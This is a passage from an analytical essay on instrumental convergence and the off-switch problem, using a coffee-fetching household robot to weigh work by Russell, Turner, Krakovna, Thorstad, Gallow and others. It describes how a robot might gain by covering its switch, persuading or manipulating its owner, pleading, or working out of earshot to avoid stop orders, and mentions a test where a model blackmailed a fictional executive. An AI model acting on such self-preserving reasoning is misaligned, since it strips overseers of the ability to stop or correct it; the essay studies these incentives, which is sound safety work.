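Researchers can also look for an incentive without knowing any of these numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram includes the agent's decision, its utility (here the reward) and the things that connect them. For the coffee errand, one path runs as follows:

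Robot covers the switch or not → owner can switch it off or not → robot stays on or not → coffee arrives or not → reward

Covering the switch can also affect the reward along a second path, which does not depend on whether the robot is switched off. Covering it takes time, and the delay may spoil the coffee, which would lower the reward. This possible loss is the drawback of preventing a shutdown, while the benefit comes through the first path.

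Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by comparing two expected rewards. The first is the reward the agent expects under an optimal policy. The second is the reward it would expect if one variable, such as whether the robot stays on, took the value it would have had under a different decision, while every other effect of the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision makes the two rewards differ.

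If c is above p, the robot's best policy is to leave the switch alone, which gives an expected reward of 1 − p. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on without spending time fitting the cover, its expected reward would rise to 1. That is higher whenever p is above zero, so the robot has an incentive to control whether it stays on even when covering the switch would be a mistake. By this definition, Russell is right that the incentive exists "however small" p is. But his further claim, that the best plan always includes acting on the incentive, holds only if c is zero.

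Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. Whether it exists in a particular home depends on the probabilities and rewards there, and they acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. A designer can use it to learn that the switch lies on a path to the reward, but not whether the robot would lose a little reward or a lot by being switched off.

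An agent has a control incentive on something only if it can affect that thing and would benefit from doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticise an earlier definition that required only the benefit. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. A robot might benefit from preventing power cuts, but it has no control incentive on them if nothing it does affects the grid. Carey and colleagues add that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

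The definition also excludes side effects. Suppose the robot always charges with its back to the wall, which hides its switch. If staying on made no difference to its reward, the robot would have no control incentive on the switch, even though it always hid the switch while charging.

A designer can remove the incentive by cutting either half of the path. One way is to cut the link from the robot's decision to the switch, for instance by putting the switch in a locked cupboard the robot cannot reach. This is difficult because the robot also influences the person with the key. If the owner switches the robot off whenever it is noisy, the robot's decision still affects the switch through the noise and the owner's response to it.

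The other way is to stop the switch from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends posts and earns reward when users click on them. The program may have an incentive to change users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to get. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. It still has an incentive to choose posts that the user would like.

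The equivalent for the coffee robot would be to give it full credit for the coffee whenever the owner switches it off. Going ahead would then be worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1, and prevention, at 1 − c, could never be better. But the designer also has to make sure that the robot has no other incentive to prevent the switch-off. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that chooses its actions in an artificial "planning world", where it has no direct incentive to stop anyone from pressing its stop button. Its reward function may still create an indirect incentive, most obviously if it rewards the agent for keeping people away from the button.

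Raising c can make the path not worth using, though it doesn't remove it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes building a machine and its button so that tampering would use a lot of physical resources. In its example, an agent that makes cars would make fewer of them if it stopped to press or disable the button. However, c depends on whichever available method uses the fewest resources, so a steel cage around the switch doesn't raise c if the robot can persuade the owner to go out for the evening.

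### What LeCun, Zador and Russell disagreed about

Russell presented his toy problem in reply to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American opinion piece in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, LeCun gave five answers. Two concern safeguards in the machine's objective, which affect whether a robot would act on its reason to stay on, not whether it has that reason. Two others are that even a very intelligent machine can be physically attacked and that people could build a second machine to stop it. These affect whether resistance would succeed, and they would also raise the robot's c if it expected to lose such a fight.

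LeCun's remaining answer, which bears directly on P3, is that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. This is largely right for a bounded task. The slogan about fetching coffee leaves out that the task ends, unlike that of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) treated Russell's coffee example as essentially the same as Bostrom's, despite this difference.

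Russell did not answer this point in the exchange, but it leaves three difficulties. First, the owner may need to switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, for example if it is about to scald the cat. Second, household robots will also have standing tasks, such as keeping the house in order, and LeCun's answer doesn't apply to these because no delivery ends the job. Third, the robot may not be certain it has finished. In a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) raised the problem of suspend buttons even for the task of filling a cauldron. A robot that has set down the cup might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it brought the wrong drink. Staying on to correct the mistake would then be worth at most 0.001 of a coffee. This is slightly more than the zero that LeCun's answer implies, but almost any drawback to preventing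 the switch-off would outweigh it.

Zador argued that attacking people would almost never be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. Unless the robot was omnipotent, killing people would carry a considerable risk of retaliation, perhaps by "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

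Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the problem didn't refute this. He added that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is valid but not natural or likely.

In terms of the break-even sum, Zador was arguing that c is very high for violence. For a household robot he is surely right, since attacking the owner would probably end its service, and fetching coffee isn't worth that risk. But the robot could instead ask the owner to wait, work in another room or cover the switch, and each option has its own value of c. Zador's objection is strong against Russell's most lurid example, but it doesn't refute P3. He even assumes, in his force field example, that the robot has a reason to protect the switch.

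Later in the thread, LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than objectives that designers build in. He cited orangutans, which are not social and don't try to dominate. The example shows that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show how much weight a planning machine would give to staying on. The sums above show that weight for a robot that maximises expected reward. LeCun's claim holds for a robot with a 1 per cent risk of failing to deliver one coffee, but not for one that faces a 1 per cent risk each day of being permanently switched off during a year of housekeeping.

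Bengio summed up the dispute as one about whether people can handle machines whose objectives don't match their own, and the thread then turned mainly to safeguards. Much of the earlier disagreement arose because the participants assumed different task environments. Russell's toy problem included a reliable weapon that the robot could use without penalty, and it ended when the coffee arrived, while Zador imagined a world in which people fight back. Each could be right about the environment he had in mind. Applying either argument to a real home would require knowing how often the owner presses the switch, how long the robot then stays off and what the robot would lose by interfering. It would also require some idea of which goals the robot is likely to have, because a result about fetching coffee may not hold for other goals.

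## Whether most goals favour staying on

The calculations for one coffee and for a year of housekeeping show how much reason a robot has to stay on during a particular task. P3 is about most tasks, so it also requires a way of counting them. The simplest way is to treat every possible goal as equally likely.

Suppose the robot can settle in any of ten states, such as "off", "mopping the kitchen" and "minding the cat", and can leave any of them except "off". A computer draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The robot's goal is to spend the long run in the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is best for one reward function in ten. For the other nine, being switched off for good would keep the robot out of the highest-reward state.

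By the same count, mopping the kitchen forever is not the best outcome under nine in ten reward functions. But the robot can still go from the kitchen to the cat, whereas being switched off prevents it from going on to do anything else.

The proportion changes if the robot is short-sighted. A robot that cares only about the next moment compares the reward for being off with the reward for the one state it would otherwise be in, and each is higher for half of the reward functions. The proportion also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the model merges the nine working states into two, "off" is best for one reward function in three.

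### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of count into a theorem that doesn't require drawing rewards at random. They fix what an agent can do in a Markov decision process, then rearrange the values of any reward function among the states. With three states and rewards of 5, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements, and "off" gets the 5 in two of them. With ten states and ten different rewards, there are 3,628,800 arrangements, and "off" gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, or one in ten.

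"Most" in their theorem refers to these arrangements. They consider an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, and any single state it could stay in. For every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour that state. Since an agent can't leave a permanent shutdown state, they conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

The proof relies on a symmetry between outcomes. The outcomes the robot can reach by staying on must include a copy of those it can reach by switching off. Being off forever and mopping forever match because each is a single state the robot can occupy indefinitely. Whenever a reward function makes "off" best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "mopping" produces another that makes staying on best. Staying on also gives access to eight more states, which is why the large majority of reward functions favour it.

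Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot stuck in one state averages 1/2. A robot that can choose which of two states to stay in averages 2/3, and one with nine to choose from averages 9/10. Keeping options open therefore tends to increase power, though the paper also gives an example in which seeking power is not the best course under most reward functions.

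The result is general and assumes little about what the agent wants. In the paper's example, the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. Similarly, most ways of scoring a house would favour a robot that stays on, including those that give a flooded bathroom the highest score.

Most arrangements of a sensible scoring system for housework are absurd, and designers don't choose among them at random. The proportion that favours staying on is therefore a poor guide to whether the one a manufacturer chose would favour it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some arrangements than others, and usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

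The theorem's result about permanent shutdown also doesn't apply if the owner turns the robot back on every morning, because the robot can then reach every other state from "off". A single night off makes no difference to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

### From optimal policies to trained robots

An optimal policy gets the highest expected reward possible in its environment. Turner and colleagues pointed out that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people. The researchers expected their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too, but they didn't prove it.

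Turner later added a footnote to the paper saying that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this is only sometimes roughly true. He has also argued that trained systems do not aim at reward. During training, reward adjusts the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely. A robot rewarded for clean floors might have learned to mop whenever it sees a mop, without caring about reward or floors.

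Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, which means that changing an agent's goal can change its choice. They show that if enough changes of goal would turn a choice of shutdown into a choice to stay on, the agent stays on for most goals. The result covers a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience and are far from optimal.

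A household robot is retargetable in most of what it does, since its owner can send it to the laundry instead of the kitchen. But its response to the off switch may not be retargetable. If its designers made it stop at every press, changing its chore wouldn't change that response, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem therefore covers robots whose response to the switch depends on their current goal, which is what P4 asserts.

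In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) used this theorem to study goals that training could produce. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one its trainers used, but the agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for it. They call the set of all reward functions that meet this condition the training-compatible goal set.

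In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is at the end of the level throughout training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training equally well. In a test with the coin somewhere else, agents ignored it and ran to the end. A household robot's training could leave the same ambiguity about its switch. If people switched it off in training only when its chores were done, then "finish the chores" and "finish the chores, but stop if someone reaches for the switch" would both fit everything it had done. The two goals would lead to different behaviour the first time its owner reached for the switch halfway through the washing-up.

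Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and others lead to states it can return to repeatedly. Rewards in these unvisited states had no effect on training, so swapping them between states produces another goal in the training-compatible set.

Suppose the robot is in a house it has never seen, and two possible goals fit its training equally well. The first gives a reward of 5 for "off" and 2 for each step of mopping. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In this model the robot collects the reward for "off" only once, so shutting down is worth 5. Mopping indefinitely is worth 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4, so the robot shuts down. The second goal swaps the two rewards, which makes "off" worth 2 and mopping indefinitely worth 10, so the robot stays on.

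If there are n such states to return to, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with n different goals that favour staying on, so at least n in every n + 1 goals favour staying on. With nine states, that is nine in ten, the same as in the simple count. The proportion rises as the robot gives more weight to the future, because more states then qualify.

To turn this proportion into a probability, they assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with non-negative rewards, a finite number of states and no route back to states seen in training. The assumption about rewards excludes the earlier robot that loses points for broken plates.

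### Does training leave the switch undecided?

Thorstad argues that it is implausible to treat the goal as chosen at random. If you came across an unattended pet albino snake, you would presumably walk away, even if you had never been in that situation before. Having the option to steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children would not make you much less likely to walk away. But if every goal that fitted your experience were equally likely, each extra option would make walking away less likely.

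Thorstad argues that trained systems also apply what they learn in one situation to others, because they learn to represent relevant features such as theft and danger. Their behaviour in new situations is imperfect, but a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a robot that has learned to stop when people press its switch in a hundred homes will probably stop in the next one. A goal that favours stopping in those hundred homes but resisting in the next would also fit the training, but there is little reason to expect a robot to learn it.

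The objection means that the nine-in-ten figure fails as a forecast. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of the nine stay-on goals paired with it. The chance that the robot ends up with a goal that favours shutdown can then be as high as w/(w + 9), which is one half when w is 9 and 99 per cent when w is 891. We can't work out w by counting goals, and varied training with the switch could plausibly make it very large.

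The best reply is that training can only teach what it covers. Thorstad allows that present training may include few shutdown requests, though he adds that this isn't what the theorem shows. A robot might practise folding towels thousands of times and almost never be switched off halfway through one. Neither of the two goals about chores and the switch would then be strange. Training that rewards finished towels might even favour the goal that ignores the switch.

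*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward and training would strengthen those goals. However, this argument concerns very advanced systems that already have misaligned goals and can predict how their supervisors will respond. It shows that training could make goals that favour staying on more likely than other goals, but not that this happens in a household robot.

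For a manufacturer, the practical question is whether people often switched the robot off in the middle of chores during training. If they did, and the robot was rewarded for stopping, Thorstad's argument is strong. If they only switched it off at the end of the day, Krakovna and Kramar are right that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what the robot will do when someone interrupts it.

### Random desires and weak biases

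In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, and still finds little support for the idea that it would preserve itself. He represents Sia's desires by a function that gives each possible world a higher number the better it satisfies them, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. For any two acts with different expected consequences, there are infinitely many desires that favour each. Whether one act is more likely to be rational than the other therefore depends on how probable the various desires are.

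Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve the agent's desires, and those that allow more choices later. He counts any probability above 1/n of picking an option as a bias when the agent has n options, so 11 per cent would count if there were ten. He finds no general bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to choices that promote it.

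This result partly overlaps with that of Turner and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. A robot that stays on usually has more choices later, and Gallow accepts that the bias towards later choices can favour survival in particular decisions. But in comments on his draft, he noted that options with more later choices also tend to leave more to chance, so two of his biases can favour opposite options. He did not know which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

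Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that something would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, the switch cover isn't always worth fitting, even though staying on is useful.

Gallow's finding is hard to apply to a household robot because it assumes desires drawn at random. Those include wanting the house to fill with dust, and a robot with that desire may be content to be off. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. If it does, a finding about random desires is no better a reason to be reassured about the robot than a theorem about shuffled rewards is to be alarmed.

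*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a little more of the convergence thesis, arguing that it contains some truth but is of limited use in predicting behaviour. In many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. A robot choosing between the upstairs and downstairs bathrooms is probably in such a situation. According to the paper, the thesis should predict better when agents have an opportunity to gain absolute or near-absolute power, but a household robot normally won't have that opportunity.

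Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something, such as staying on, to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports dangerous instrumental convergence.

The choice of account matters for housework. If the goal is a perfectly tidy house and the family has three small children, another hour of work may leave the chance of success at zero while bringing the house much closer to tidy. P3 uses the chance of success, which suits a task like making one coffee. For a standing task, the earlier sums used the expected number of days worked instead. Both measures compare staying on with being switched off at that moment. Sharadin's objection is therefore stronger against a thesis about all possible agents than against P3 applied to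 a task with a defined measure of success.

### An incentive for each goal separately

All these counts depend on a distribution over goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) avoids this by considering one goal at a time. If a goal takes time, and achieving it requires the agent to keep operating with the same objective, then the chance that someone will intervene lowers the expected result. Clark writes this expected loss as d = vL, where v is the probability of an intervention and L is the average loss if it happens. For a single coffee, d is the expected loss worked out earlier.

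This argument applies to any goal that meets its conditions, however common such goals are among possible goals. The conditions exclude some chores, such as making bread in a bread machine, because once the robot has started the machine, the bread will bake whether or not the robot stays on. Clark also assumes that the agent sees no chance that an intervention would correct a mistake, an assumption that belongs under P5.

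Clark calls the claim nearly analytic once these conditions are in place, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. This lets it avoid Gallow's objection about random desires but also limits what it can predict. Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Hardware failure, like being switched off, lowers the expected result for every lengthy goal, and either loss could be negligible. If a robot behaves so well that its owner hardly ever has reason to intervene, v is close to zero and no precaution that takes time or effort is worthwhile.

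Clark also tested whether language models could work out the incentive from its premises. Eight models from different developers were given a description of an agent with a settled objective that people could override. The description did not specify a goal or scenario. In 78 of the 79 answers in the main experiment, the models reasoned without relying on the content of the goal, and in 60 they stated that the agent had a reason to reduce the chance or effect of an intervention. Six of the eight models gave the full derivation in most of their answers.

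In an earlier pilot, three models declined to draw that conclusion because the description had placed the override outside the agent's control. They had a good reason, since an agent has no control incentive on something it can't influence. The test shows that models can find the reason when someone supplies the premises, which gives some support to P2. It doesn't show that a robot would assemble those premises on its own during housework, or what any model wants. The evidence is also preliminary, since Clark is the preprint's sole author and an AI model that knew the test's purpose scored the answers.

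Clark's main claim is about goals that include human welfare. A robot whose goal requires its owner to flourish would defeat that goal by harming the owner, but it could still gain by making the owner less inclined to press the switch. In a large deployment, the few people who oversee a system are a tiny fraction of the people it serves, so manipulating them might barely reduce total welfare. This reasoning is much weaker in a home where one person lives alone, because the person who holds the switch is also the only person whose welfare counts, and any harm from manipulating them counts fully against the robot's goal.

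### Keeping a goal and staying on

Clark's condition that the objective must remain the same raises the separate question of whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that it does in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Instrumental rationality concerns taking the means to the goals one has. If a robot gives up the goal of making coffee and stops looking for the kettle, it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has.

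This argument is about keeping goals, and it leaves the case for staying on largely intact. A robot can lose power while it still has the goal of delivering coffee. Before anyone presses the off switch, keeping the power on is a means to a goal the robot has at that moment, so the objection, which relies on a gap in time, doesn't apply. Gallow finds the opposite pattern, with a bias towards preserving desires but none towards survival, so one can reject one part of Bostrom's list without rejecting the other.

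Both questions arise if switching the robot off also erases its instructions. Suppose the owner plans to restart it tomorrow with gardening as its only task. The robot might then have a reason to avoid being switched off, because the floors will stay dirty, even if rationality doesn't require it to keep caring about floors. It is less clear whether the timing problem removes that reason, because here someone else changes the goal and the robot can foresee the result while it still cares about the floors.

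### The goals people give household robots

The relevant goals for a household robot are those that designers, training and owners are likely to give it. People buy such a robot for chores like cooking, cleaning, laundry and feeding the cat, all of which require it to operate for some time. This argument supports P3 better than the count of one in ten does, because it depends on what households want rather than on how a model divides up the world.

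A robot whose only goal was to break nothing, save electricity or let the baby sleep could achieve it by shutting down. Manufacturers will probably include aims like these, but seldom as the robot's only aim, because nobody would buy a robot that did nothing. A real robot would have to combine them with its chores. If the baby is asleep at three in the morning and one pan is left to wash, the robot has a reason to stay on and wash the pan, though that could probably wait until breakfast, and a reason to be off so that it doesn't wake the baby.

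## From having a reason to acting on it

Whether the robot washes the last pan or switches itself off depends on two premises. P4 is that it chooses actions by their effect on its goals, and P5 is that nothing else it wants or believes outweighs its reason to stay on. Watching the robot finish the pan wouldn't confirm either premise, because a machine can keep itself running without weighing reasons.

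### Three sources of self-preservation

Designers can build self-preservation into a robot, as they do with the rule that sends a robot vacuum cleaner to its charger. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), Briggs and Scheutz describe a more elaborate case from their research at Tufts University. They programmed a small humanoid robot to check, before obeying an order, whether it knew how to do the task, whether it could do it at that moment, whether its relationship to the speaker obliged it to obey, and whether obeying would break a norm or expose it to needless damage.

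When the robot stood near the edge of a table, it refused an order to walk forward, replying that there was no support ahead. It refused again because walking was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, it agreed, and at the next order it stepped off the table into the person's arms. The robot could not detect a lie, so it would have accepted a false promise just as readily.

Manufacturers will probably want similar rules for an expensive robot that works near stairs. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry warns against going further. He rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and wants machines to be indifferent to shutdown by authorised people. That allows a rule against falling downstairs, but not a rule against anything that stops the robot working, because such a rule would cover being switched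 off.

Self-preservation can also come from the task, as in the five-premise argument. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the same claim in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will derive the goal of surviving.

A robot whose planner is a language model has a third possible source of resistance to being switched off, because its training text is full of people and fictional machines that plead and bargain for their lives. Boudry gives this explanation for a test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He thinks the model was continuing a story of office intrigue, using patterns learned from human writing. He still considers this reason enough not to give such systems unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. A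 robot that copied a character's refusal to be unplugged would be as hard to switch off as one that had worked out the advantage of staying on.

An experimenter could try to separate the three sources by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

| Change | If built in | If derived from the task | If copied from human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second robot takes over the chores | Protection continues | Protection fades | Protection continues if the scene still reads like a threat to a character |
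| The owner's only request is for silence until morning | Protection continues | The robot switches itself off | The response depends on how dramatic the request sounds |
| The robot gets the same facts in dry technical wording | No change | No change | Protection weakens |
| The threat is one that the designers did not foresee | No response | A new precaution that suits the threat | A response familiar from stories, such as pleading |

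The results might not be this clear. A language model can copy how people reason about means and ends as well as how they plead, and its copied behaviour would then also vary with the task. A robot could also have all three sources at once. The experimenter could learn little from one striking refusal and would need many trials.

Pleading is especially weak evidence of a motive. In another experiment, Briggs and Scheutz had people order a robot to knock down a tower of cans that it appeared to have built. For some of them, the robot protested, then knelt and made a sobbing noise. Of the 23 people who saw this, 12 left the tower standing, whereas everyone who saw no protest had it knocked down. The researchers had scripted the sobbing, but a plea takes only a few seconds, so if it works this well on owners, a robot that plans its own actions might also plead as a precaution.

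### The argument from evolution

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, Scientific American, 2019) argues that machines lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve. Natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because intelligence helped them survive and reproduce. Natural selection also built those goals, as instincts, into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through this process, so their intelligence is "decoupled" from survival and can serve whatever goals people set.

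Boudry also explains why people expect otherwise. Until recently, the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection, and almost all of those have to stay alive to pass on their genes. He compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders select for cooperativeness and obedience. But he would expect systems that copy themselves and compete without human supervision to resist being switched off.

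This is a good argument against expecting a household robot to have an instinct that nobody gave it, but as Russell replied in the 2019 debate, self-protection derived from a goal doesn't need an instinct. Fourie (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. A machine's purpose comes from its makers and users, as a bed's does, but if the machine is to achieve that purpose, it must have whatever the purpose requires. A robot that is to run a house for a year needs power, just as a bed needs a frame strong enough to hold a sleeper.

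Boudry answers the derived route directly by pointing out that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate, although it can't deliver mate unplugged. But P2 is false of a chess engine, so its behaviour can't show what a machine would do if it understood that being unplugged would stop it from reaching its goal. His better point is that the engine's goal is confined to one game, or even one move. Running a house requires a goal that lasts through interruptions and from one week to the next, but that goal needn't persist after the owner has said to stop. Boudry is right that designers could make the goal end at that point.

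The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects Hinton's version for another reason. He told Quanta Magazine that a system would care about its survival only if it had a precarious body that it constantly had to maintain. Survival would then be its core goal, and people's errands would come second. He imagines a robot that overheats as it works and asks whether a chore could wait until tomorrow. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but a robot could cover its switch to get the coffee delivered without caring whether it exists.

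In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replied that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives. Yet in the same thread he said that laws affect behaviour by creating instrumental subgoals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment. If that subgoal is strong enough to keep people from stealing, instrumental subgoals aren't always weak.

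Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A robot needs power to do its chores, much as the agent needed keys to open chests, so it could conceivably come to value staying on for its own sake. LeCun's distinction between subgoals and objectives would then no longer help. Thorstad considers such errors less likely in capable systems with broad training, and the key collector was a very simple agent.

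### Whether trained robots choose by consequences

Derived self-preservation depends on P4, and training doesn't guarantee that P4 is true. Turner argues that trained systems don't aim at reward, but his argument doesn't establish what they learn instead. Training might strengthen only separate routines, such as recognising rubbish, gripping it and steering towards the bin. The robot would then clear the floor without comparing outcomes, so it wouldn't protect its switch even if it could predict what pressing it would do.

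However, training can also strengthen a routine that compares possible actions and picks whichever leaves the floor clearest. The robot would then choose actions by their consequences, and its goal would be a clear floor rather than the reward. Turner's argument therefore counts against reward being the robot's goal, but the robot could still have a different one. It might even have reason to protect that goal, because it could predict that retraining would leave the floors less clear.

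Some defenders of P4 make the stronger claim that capable agents will act as if they maximised expected utility, because they would remove wasteful inconsistencies like those of Omohundro's traveller. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, cautions that it may not be obvious that this model fits artificial agents well.

The argument has gaps. An inconsistency harms the robot only if something exploits it, and nobody is likely to offer a household robot a series of trades between mopping the hall, the kitchen and the stairs. Removing every inconsistency would also take computing power that the robot could use to recognise spilt milk. Successful organisations have the same fault. On a board of three, majority votes can favour plan A over B, B over C, and C over A, even when each member's preferences are consistent.

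Proving that the robot is a maximiser would not show that it would protect itself from being switched off either, because someone can write down a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever a robot does. A robot that hands its owner the plug maximises a function that ranks doing so highest. P4 therefore has to concern particular goals, such as clear floors and delivered coffee, and evidence for it has to come from how the robot pursues them.

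The best evidence for P4 is that long tasks are hard to complete without correcting mistakes along the way. Cooking dinner might take 20 steps, each of which goes right 95 per cent of the time. If one failure ruins the meal, the robot succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. If it notices and corrects nine failures in ten, each step goes right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the whole meal succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers and buyers will prefer the robot that corrects itself, and to correct itself, a robot has to compare what happened with what it was trying to achieve.

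Correcting mistakes after they happen is still not enough to make a robot guard its off switch, because it can't correct anything once it is off. It would have to anticipate someone pressing the switch. Some household jobs, such as leaving out enough food for the cat before a weekend without power, do favor robots that anticipate. P4 is therefore plausible for a robot that manages such jobs reliably, though its network might use foresight for the cat food and a fixed habit for the off switch.

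Selection also acts on that habit. Buyers will return a robot that won't switch off, just as a breeder won't breed from a dog that bites. But buyers can only select against behavior they notice, and a robot that saves its noisy jobs for when the owner is out, so that nobody stops it, would seem considerate.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in the Quanta Magazine essay that intelligent agents don't behave as the argument predicts. She points out that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid being stopped. But people do take small precautions, such as waiting for a gap in the traffic on the way to the café. They don't go further partly because they care about things besides the coffee, and P5 rules out such competing goals.

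### Weighing the coffee against the owner's instructions

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A machine with several final goals could likewise have a reason to stay on and not act on it. Thorstad argues in his paper on the shutdown problem that we can't infer from this reason alone that the machine will try to stay on. We would also need to know what its final goals are and how much weight it gives each one.

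Suppose that, for the coffee robot, delivering the coffee is worth 1 and obeying the owner's instruction to leave its switch uncovered is worth w. As before, p is the chance that the owner presses the switch before the coffee arrives, and c is the loss from fitting a cover.

- Obeying is worth (1 − p) + w.
- Covering the switch is worth 1 − c.

The robot obeys if w is greater than p − c. With p at 0.1 and c at 0.02, that threshold is 0.08, so the robot needs to value the instruction only about a twelfth as much as the coffee.

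The result changes when the owner tells the robot to stop at once. If it obeys, it is certain to lose the coffee, so p is 1. If it can still cover the switch in time at the same loss, it obeys only if w is above 0.98. A robot with w at 0.5 would leave its switch uncovered all morning, as instructed, and then cover it when told to stop. So its obedience on mornings when nobody tells it to stop would be poor evidence of how it would respond to that order.

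A standing task raises the required weight further. In the earlier year of housekeeping, full protection from permanent switch-off was worth about 268.5 days of work. If the robot loses w only once for disobeying, w must exceed 268.5 days of work minus whatever the robot loses by fitting the cover. If it loses w every day the cover stays on, a w of about 0.74 of a day's work is enough. So how the designer counts disobedience can matter as much as the size of w.

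Designers could avoid choosing a number by ranking every instruction above any amount of housework. Under the strictest version of this rule, the robot would give up a year's work to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of having misheard an order. A very large but finite w would avoid that extreme, if the designers had some idea of the largest task the robot would ever have.

Another gap remains even if w is larger, because the robot can avoid being told to stop. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. A robot that values obedience could similarly prefer to make the coffee unless told to stop. But such a dog might also learn to eat behind a hedge, where its owner won't see it and give the order. The robot likewise does best if the order never comes, because it can then deliver the coffee without disobeying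 anyone. This gives it a reason to work out of earshot, and the designers would need to add another term to its goals to counter that.

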